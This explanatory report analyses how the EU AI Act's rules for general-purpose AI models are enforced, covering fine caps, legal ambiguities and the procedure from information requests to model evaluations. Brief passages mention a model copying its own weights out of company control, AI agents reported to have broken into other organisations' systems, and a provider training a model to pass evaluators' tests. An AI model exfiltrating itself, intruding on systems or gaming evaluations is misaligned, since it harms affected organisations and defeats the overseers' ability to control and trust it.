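# Fines and grace periods in the EU AI Act, and whether they deter frontier AI companies

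## What the AI Act requires of frontier model providers, and from when

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished applications such as chatbots or facial recognition programs, but Chapter V covers the models these applications run on. The journalist Bertuzzi recalls in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that lawmakers first meant to regulate only applications and added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022.

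Chapter V of the AI Act applies to frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. If they break the chapter's rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine deters when the company expects to lose more by breaking the rules than by following them. The expected loss from a breach depends on the size of the fine, how likely the Commission is to find and punish the breach, and how soon it would do so.

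### Which models, and which companies

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission supplied one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

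A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic. The number needed to train a model grows roughly with its parameters (its adjustable values) multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both model size and the amount of data. A model with one billion parameters and a large training set typically needs about 10^23 operations, which is very little by the standards of a frontier company. The threshold is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, because it does one narrow job. Models below the threshold can still meet the definition if they are versatile.

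The stricter duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists these large-scale risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

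How a company counts operations can determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold of 10^25. The European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates private synthetic data and discards most of it, the computation for the discarded part counts too. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. When a company distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, by training it on the parent's outputs, the computation that went into the parent does not count either. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below 10^25. The Commission would then have to rely on the capability criterion or on its power to designate.

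Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can be fined for failing to do so. Because companies allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects an estimate before the run begins. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on the safeguards it has built in, because the Commission still counts a risk that needs safeguards as a risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

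The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. This applies wherever the company is based, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Few businesses make changes that large, so the duties mostly stay with the original developers.

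Research, testing and development before release fall outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model can count as placed on the market even if the company offers it to no one, provided the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This boundary has some practical importance for companies that keep their strongest models in-house for months, and no court has yet ruled on where it lies. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

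### The duties

Four duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which is current to 27 July 2026, the provider must:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and supply it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
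- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the notices with which rights holders reserve their works;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office (the training-data summary).

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier company cannot use it for its largest model, even if it publishes the parameters.

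Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office also counts major security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control.

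These duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large training run that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

An outsider could establish a breach of the first layer more easily than a breach of the second. Anyone can see whether a company has published a training-data summary. For the second layer, the Commission's standard is that risk mitigation be "effective, adequate, and proportionate". Informed people will disagree about whether a company meets that standard, and much of the evidence is internal to the company.

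### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup of the current text. The AI Office investigates and supervises, and the Commission decides on fines.

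Member states enforce most other parts of the Act, and many have been slow to set this up. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but Marcelin notes that as of March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The rules for models do not depend on those authorities. A 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so the Office now oversees both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, for example. Its powers over systems come from separate articles with their own fines.

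The Commission does much of its supervision through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code sets out specific measures for meeting the Act's general requirements. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

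A company has the same duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it proves that it complies. The European Commission will focus on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and may treat the commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must explain to the AI Office what it does instead, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. However, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Only European harmonised standards (technical norms that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request) can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

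Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the code of practice on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as it stood in September 2026, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok and now SpaceX's AI division, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, the notable exception among the leading Western developers, refused to sign any of the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

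A company's decision to sign the Code is weak evidence of whether fines deter it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes it as a success that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code. But a company may sign because it fears a fine, because it wants a smoother relationship with its supervisor, or because it was already doing most of what the Code commits it to.

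### The three dates

Chapter V took effect in stages, which the Commission summarises in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Date | What happens | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply | Models new to the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines | The same models |
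| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for compliance | Older models, on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The gap between the first two dates comes from Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act applies. Under point (b), in the version on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V and the chapter on penalties apply from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the provision on fines for model providers. Article 101 therefore fell under the Act's general starting date a year later, as did the articles that let the Commission demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures. This created a grace year in which the Commission had no means of compelling companies to meet their legal duties. Since August 2025, however, the Commission has been able to designate models as carrying systemic risk, and to accept or reject a provider's arguments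 against that status.

The third date rests on Article 111(3), under which providers of older models must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027.

In July 2026, days before enforcement was to start, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The amendment delays rules for high-risk AI systems, so calling it a "delay to the AI Act" can mislead. The main rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields, such as biometrics and the administration of justice, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. These reasons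 apply less to the model rules, because the Code of Practice serves in place of standards and the Commission alone enforces those rules.

The Omnibus leaves all three model dates in place. According to the official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, it replaces points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and adds a point (d), but leaves point (b) unchanged. In Article 111, it replaces paragraph 2 and adds a paragraph 4. Paragraph 3, which sets the 2027 deadline for older models, appears unaltered in the amended version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The new paragraph 4 covers a different duty. It gives companies whose generative AI systems were on sale before August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output as machine-made.

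The Omnibus also left the duties and the fines unchanged. Its amendments follow the order of the Act and go from Article 50 to Article 56, from Article 77 to Article 95, and from Article 99 to Article 111. They skip the articles on model providers' duties, the Commission's powers over those providers, and the fines they face. The only change within Chapter V is to Article 56, on codes of practice. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU by a formal legal act, on the ground that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval.

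## How the law sets the size of a fine

The Commission's power to fine model providers comes from the six short paragraphs of Article 101. The text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, sets a maximum fine, lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to one, and names a few factors for deciding the amount. It contains no tariff, minimum or starting figure. A company can therefore work out the largest fine it could face, but has little basis for predicting the likely one.

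### The cap

If T is the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine, or cap, is the higher of two amounts:

cap = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The percentage and the fixed amount are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The cap is €15 million for every company below that turnover and rises in proportion to turnover above it.

| Turnover | 3% of turnover | Cap | Cap as a share of turnover |
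|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| €350 billion | €10.5 billion | €10.5 billion | 3% |

The fixed amount affects small companies most. In theory, the Commission could fine a start-up with €10 million in annual revenue more than it earns in a year. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems and prohibited practices, caps small firms' fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. The article's wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits this protection to fines under Article 99, so a small model provider has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

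For a frontier company, only the percentage matters. It applies to worldwide revenue, including revenue from businesses unrelated to AI, so a company with modest European sales can still face a large fine. But the cap does not depend on how much the company gained from the breach or how much harm the breach caused. If a breach is worth 5% of a year's turnover to a company, the largest possible fine recovers only three fifths of the gain.

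### What the Commission can fine

The Commission may impose a fine when it finds that a provider, intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the "relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information or documents under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as reducing a systemic risk or withdrawing a model;
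- failed to give the Commission access to a model so that it could evaluate it under Article 92.

Article 101 does not list the "relevant provisions", but they must include the duties in Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation and risk mitigation. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu, argues that they probably also include the more procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold, appointing an EU representative, and cooperating with the authorities. This seems right, since the duty to notify would have little force if the Commission could not punish companies that ignored it.

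A provider can incur a fine for a misleading answer even if its model complies with every other rule. The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds in Article 101. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. Those figures come from Article 99 and apply to misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains.

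Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding documents as for the underlying breach, which removes one incentive to obstruct an investigation. If the maximum were 1% for withholding documents and 3% for the breach, a company with a serious breach to hide might do better by withholding them. Under Article 101 it cannot count on a smaller fine for doing so, although the Commission could still decide that a poor answer deserves a smaller fine than a dangerous model.

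The lower tier does apply to some of the same companies when they give the AI Office misleading answers about AI systems it supervises, because the European Parliament and Council extended the tier to such answers in the Omnibus. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €400 million for a false answer about its chatbot and up to €1.2 billion for one about the underlying model.

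A model provider under scrutiny can offer to take steps against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding under Article 93(3). Breaking a binding commitment is not a separate ground for a fine under Article 101, although the Omnibus made it one for AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitment, but the Commission could then fine the provider only if the conduct fell under one of the four grounds in Article 101.

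### Intent or negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Article 101 does not define either word. In the ordinary sense, a provider is negligent if it should have known it was breaking the rules and failed to take reasonable care.

The fault requirement will rarely help a company that has not published its training-data summary, because the duty is explicit and the AI Office supplies the template. It could help a company whose safeguards failed after extensive testing, because the company could argue that it took as much care as anyone could have expected at the time. The requirement therefore offers the best defence under the safety rules for models with systemic risk, where the duties are vaguest.

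The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how such arguments may go. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) has a separate section on intent or negligence, with X's arguments and the Commission's replies. X also complained of a lack of legal clarity and guidance, but the Commission still fined it. Model providers will find that complaint harder to make, because the Commission has given them guidelines and a Code of Practice.

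### From the cap to an amount

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Act does not specify how much weight a commitment carries or require that it lower the fine, though the Commission's guidelines allow for a reduction.

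Article 99 has a longer list of factors for AI systems, including the company's financial capacity, cooperation with the authorities and previous infringements. Freshfields concludes that the shorter list for models makes fines somewhat harder to predict. The Commission can still consider cooperation or repeat offences when it assesses gravity or proportionality, but no provision requires it to.

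Article 101 also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and these aims can conflict. A fine of €15 million might be proportionate for a late document, but it would not deter a company with €350 billion in annual turnover, which makes that much in sales in less than half an hour. To deter a company of that size, the Commission has to base the fine on the company's size as well as the seriousness of the offence.

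In the X case, Commission officials said that the DSA requires "proportional fines", not percentage fines, and that they had considered the seriousness and duration of the infringements instead of calculating the fine from total turnover (Eunews, 2025). The DSA's cap works similarly to the AI Act's, so the Commission may well take the same approach to fines in cases about AI models. If it does, tripling a company's revenue would triple the cap but might not change the fine much.

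The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on fines under Article 101, with "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them. This power comes from Article 261 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to the recital (explanatory note) printed beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Court can therefore replace the Commission's figure with its own as well as check whether the Commission acted lawfully, so a company that appeals takes some risk of paying more.

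### Whose turnover counts

The cap depends on the turnover of the "provider". For a company inside a large group, whether that term means the company or the whole group can affect the cap more than the percentage does. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €2 billion develops and markets a model, and its group has a turnover of €350 billion. The cap is €60 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, and €10.5 billion if the group's does.

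The wording gives a company some support for the narrow reading. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's markup, defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which suggests a single entity. Article 99, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, instead sets a percentage of turnover "if the offender is an undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 101 does not use the term. The Omnibus uses both terms in one sentence, which refers to AI systems developed by "providers forming part of the same undertaking". If one undertaking can contain several providers, a provider would seem to be smaller than a group.

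The case for the group reading rests mainly on the X decision. The DSA, like the AI Act, imposes its duties on a "provider". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission held that a provider "may consist of several legal entities constituting a single economic unit", and can even include a controlling shareholder. The Commission borrowed a presumption from competition cases that a parent owning 100% of a company exercises decisive influence over it unless someone proves otherwise. On that basis, it addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two holding companies above it (one of them X.AI Holdings Corp.), and Elon Musk personally. A minority stake in an AI company would not trigger this presumption.

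The decision is a weaker precedent on turnover than on liability, because a regulator can hold a parent company liable for a fine without including all of the parent's turnover when calculating the cap. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission did not base the fine on the turnover of Musk's wider businesses. That does not establish whether their turnover counts towards the cap, because the fine was far below any plausible cap.

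Freshfields reads Article 101 as referring to group turnover, without discussing how its wording differs from that of Article 99. The Commission will probably adopt the same reading, because it fits the requirement that fines be dissuasive and the alternative would let a group lower its possible fine by moving its models into a subsidiary with little revenue. But the difference in wording gives companies a serious argument to take to court.

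The choice between the two readings matters more for some companies than others. Google DeepMind develops Gemini, but Google markets it under its own name and so probably counts as the provider. Google earns nearly all of its parent Alphabet's revenue, so even the narrow reading could lead to a very high cap. For xAI, the difference depends on how SpaceX has organised its AI division. SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts on either reading if SpaceX itself places Grok on the market, but only on the group reading if a separate subsidiary does.

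### Which year counts

Article 101 refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year" without specifying whether that year precedes the breach or the Commission's decision, and it could be either. The difference is small for a mature company, but AI companies can grow so fast that using the year before the decision makes the cap on the fine several times higher.

Suppose a company triples its revenue every year, from €4 billion in 2025 to €12 billion in 2026, €36 billion in 2027 and €108 billion in 2028. It breaks the rules in 2026, and the Commission fines it in 2028.

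| Reading | Turnover that counts | Cap | Cap as a share of 2028 turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the decision | €36 billion (2027) | €1.08 billion | 1% |
| Year before the breach | €4 billion (2025) | €120 million | 0.11% |

The "preceding financial year" in Article 101 more naturally means the year before the decision, because the phrase applies to fines that the Commission "may impose", and the Commission imposes a fine on the day it decides. The Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) shows that Irish legislators removed this doubt when they applied the DSA, by counting the financial year "preceding the date of the decision". The AI Act doesn't mention the date of the decision there, so a fast-growing company would have good reason to argue for an earlier year, when its turnover was lower.

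Even on the reading less favourable to the company, the cap lags behind its growth. A company that triples its revenue every year faces a maximum fine of 1% of its revenue in the year it is fined, because 3% of the previous year's revenue is 1% of that year's. Each year the Commission takes to reach a decision also triples such a company's cap.

### Several breaches at once

Article 101 allows "fines not exceeding 3%" of turnover when the Commission finds one of the four kinds of conduct. It does not specify whether a provider that commits several breaches faces one cap for all of them or one for each. If a company with a turnover of €40 billion fails to assess its model's risks, misleads the Commission about it and then refuses access to the model, its maximum total fine is €1.2 billion under a single cap and €3.6 billion under three.

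In its X decision, the Commission set a separate sum for each of three breaches, which Kroet listed as €45 million for the misleading blue checkmarks, €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data and €35 million for the inadequate advertising register. The total was well below the DSA's cap of 6%, so the decision did not settle whether the cap applies to each sum or to all three together. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have a good case for separate fines where the conduct is distinct, as with a safety failure and a later lie about it. Its case would be weaker where one omission breaches two provisions, because proportionality counts against punishing the same omission twice.

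A company can also be fined under more than one regime. The AI Office can fine it under Article 101 for a model and under the new Article 75c for an AI system built on that model, and the DSA may also apply if the system is part of a very large platform. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council ask authorities to take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

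### Daily penalties

A fine punishes what a company has already done. Once the company has paid, continuing the breach costs it nothing more until the Commission completes another case. With a periodic penalty payment, by contrast, the company owes more for each day it fails to comply. These payments are especially useful against a company that withholds documents, since it can stop the charge at any time by handing them over.

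Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only once, where it requires the Commission to consider gravity and the other factors "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". It is doubtful that the Commission can impose such a payment on a model provider, because the article's opening words, which create the power, refer only to fines. The article also sets no daily rate and no start or end point for the payments, and its paragraphs on the company's right to be heard and on the Court's jurisdiction cover only fines.

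The phrase looks like a leftover from drafting. Algolia's *Article 72a* reproduces an earlier draft, from before the provision received its current number. That draft also contains the phrase without granting the power.

The strongest evidence against an implied power to impose daily penalties under Article 101 comes from the Omnibus. In Article 75c, the EU's legislators explicitly gave the AI Office daily penalties for AI systems, up to 5% of average daily turnover, to enforce information requests, inspections, corrective actions and binding commitments. They could have amended Article 101 in the same law to add similar penalties, but did not.

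The Commission probably has no power to impose daily penalties on model providers, and a company that received one would have good grounds to challenge it. The Commission's implementing regulation provides some evidence for such a power, because its rules on limitation periods refer several times to fines "or periodic penalty payments". But the regulation's recitals describe Article 101(1) as a power to fine. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission only to set procedures for decisions under that power, so it could not have used the regulation to give itself a new kind of penalty.

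The missing power would have let the Commission charge a company with €40 billion in annual turnover up to about €5.5 million a day, or 5% of its average daily turnover. At that rate, the company's payments would equal the 3% cap on fines after 219 days. The same is true of any company large enough for the percentage to set its cap, because both amounts are proportional to turnover. The Commission has slower ways to respond to a continuing breach of the model rules. It can count the breach's duration towards the fine, and it can fine the provider again if the provider then ignores a formal request under Article 93 to comply.

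### How the cap compares

The cap for model providers is low compared with those in the EU's other main digital laws. Christoph compares it with the 6% maximum in the DSA and the 4% maximum in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest platforms, allows fines of up to 10%.

| Law | Maximum share of worldwide turnover | Maximum at €40 billion turnover |
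|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | 10% | €4 billion |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% | €2.8 billion |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €2.4 billion |
| GDPR | 4% | €1.6 billion |
| AI Act, model providers | 3% | €1.2 billion |

The comparison shows how much discretion the Commission has in setting fines. A higher maximum does not necessarily lead to higher fines, and differences in enforcement also matter. Christoph notes that national authorities enforce the GDPR, with uneven resources and results, whereas the Commission fines model providers directly.

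Neither Article 101 nor its recital explains why the figure is 3%. The recital calls only for "appropriate levels of fines". The drafting history suggests that the figure came from elsewhere in the Act. When negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, Agence Europe reported maximums of 7% for prohibited practices, 3% for breaches of other obligations and 1.5% for inaccurate information. In the text that member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the article on model providers had the same 3% and €15 million figures as the general tier for breaches of other obligations (*Article 72a*, 2024). The negotiators probably carried those figures over without separately calculating what would deter a model developer. As a result, a company that fails to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon faces the same percentage cap as one that neglects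 an ordinary duty for a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants.

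## The steps from an information request to a fine

Before the Commission can fine a model provider, it must gather evidence, tell the provider what it believes went wrong, and let the provider reply. Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the AI Act outline these steps. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine.

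Suppose that Tarn, an American company with a turnover of €40 billion, releases a model with systemic risk in the EU in January 2027. The AI Office suspects that Tarn never properly tested whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. That failure would breach Article 55, and the fine for it is capped at €1.2 billion.

### The informal dialogue

The suspicion may come from the AI Office's own monitoring or from outside. Companies that build on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, using the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert" about a model if a majority of its members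 agree. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

The AI Office would probably start by talking to Tarn. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Tarn has a general duty to cooperate, but no provision specifies what it must hand over in such a dialogue or by when. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quotes an official who in March 2026 found larger providers hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Commission could not yet compel anyone at that time.

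Tarn should still be careful about what it tells the AI Office informally. Article 101(1)(b) allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The second half does not mention Article 91, so the Commission could try to apply it to a false statement made in an informal meeting. A court might well disagree, because both halves are in point (b) and Article 91 itself mentions fines for supplying such information.

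The informal stage ends when the AI Office decides that voluntary cooperation is not enough. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

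### The request for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, and a deadline, which the Commission chooses. Tarn can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. Tarn's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but Tarn remains responsible for any errors.

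The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the first requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so a request to Tarn is not an accusation.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". That wording matters because "simple request" has a settled meaning elsewhere in EU law. Under competition law and the DSA, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a false answer to either, but for not answering only if it asked by decision.

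Article 91 partly resembles those rules. Under paragraph 4, the request must warn of fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but the paragraph does not mention failing to reply. The DSA prescribes the same warning for its simple requests. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, a request for access to a model must warn of fines for not giving access. If Tarn read only Article 91, it might conclude that it could be fined for a bad answer but not for ignoring the request.

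Article 101(1)(b), however, allows a fine when a provider "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information", without distinguishing between simple requests and decisions. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and under Article 91(5) the provider "shall supply" the information. The legislators knew the DSA's model and could have limited fines for not responding to requests made by decision. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* likewise treats refusal as punishable on its own. The better reading is that Tarn can be liable for ignoring even the first request.

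The Commission will probably ask twice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the Commission can issue a new request if the first goes unanswered, and that the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. The Act does not require a second request, but without one, Tarn's lawyers would argue that the first, with its mild title and limited warning, gave no notice that the company could be fined for not replying. A second request with an explicit warning would answer that argument and make intent easy to prove.

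Tarn could probably gain some weeks at little risk by ignoring the first request, but it would be reckless to ignore the second. An incomplete answer to the first request may be riskier than silence, because that request does include a warning about incomplete information.

### The structured dialogue

The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", a more formal version of the earlier talks. The AI Office may start one before it requests information or access to the model, and before the Commission requests measures such as risk mitigation. Under Article 92, a dialogue held before an access request is meant to cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk, which are the subjects on which the AI Office doubts Tarn.

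Only the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with Tarn, and it does not have to. The Act does not limit how long the talks can last. Talks held before a request for measures can end the case early, because the Commission can then accept binding commitments from Tarn and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

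### Testing the model

If documents and talks do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it has not requested information first. Tarn therefore cannot prevent an evaluation by withholding documents. The AI Office must consult the Board, a body of member-state representatives, but does not need its consent.

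The Commission requests access through a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The decision can set minimum speeds, so Tarn could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The European Commission's implementing regulation lists several forms of access:

- programming interfaces;
- the source code and the model's weights (its parameters);
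- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while interacting with it.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that Tarn gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit its requests to that. Deeper access can change what an evaluation finds. Evaluators using a programming interface might see only that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. If they had the weights, they could try removing the safeguards to see how capable the model is without them, which is closer to what Tarn should have tested.

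The Commission may also require Tarn to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, where necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Tarn could read the test questions, it could learn what the AI Office suspects and train the model to handle those questions well. But companies also use such logs to help detect theft, and Article 55 obliges Tarn to protect the model against theft. A company could object on these grounds in good faith and spend weeks negotiating.

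The draft that the Commission published in March 2026 drew some immediate objections. PPC Land (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called employee-level access an inconsistent standard because it varies between providers. It also complained that companies could not contest the terms of access before having to comply. The final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but it keeps employee-level access and contains no procedure for contesting the terms beforehand.

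Tarn could go to court, because all Commission decisions under the Act are open to review, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. But under the EU treaties, a lawsuit does not suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. Without such an order, Tarn would have to give access or risk a fine for refusing.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list, or hire experts through public procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier work for the Commission; and contracts with Tarn or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. If they did, the Commission might struggle to find evaluators, because Christoph describes the pool of independent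 people qualified to assess frontier models as thin, and many of them have probably worked with a developer recently.

Tarn may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment because of such an objection only if Tarn "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. With a standing list of experts, the Commission would not need a new selection procedure for each case.

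### Opening proceedings

The Commission might not open formal proceedings until this point. Before opening them, it can use all its powers to request information, access and measures, and in an emergency it can order interim measures. By the time it opens proceedings against Tarn, it may already hold most of its evidence.

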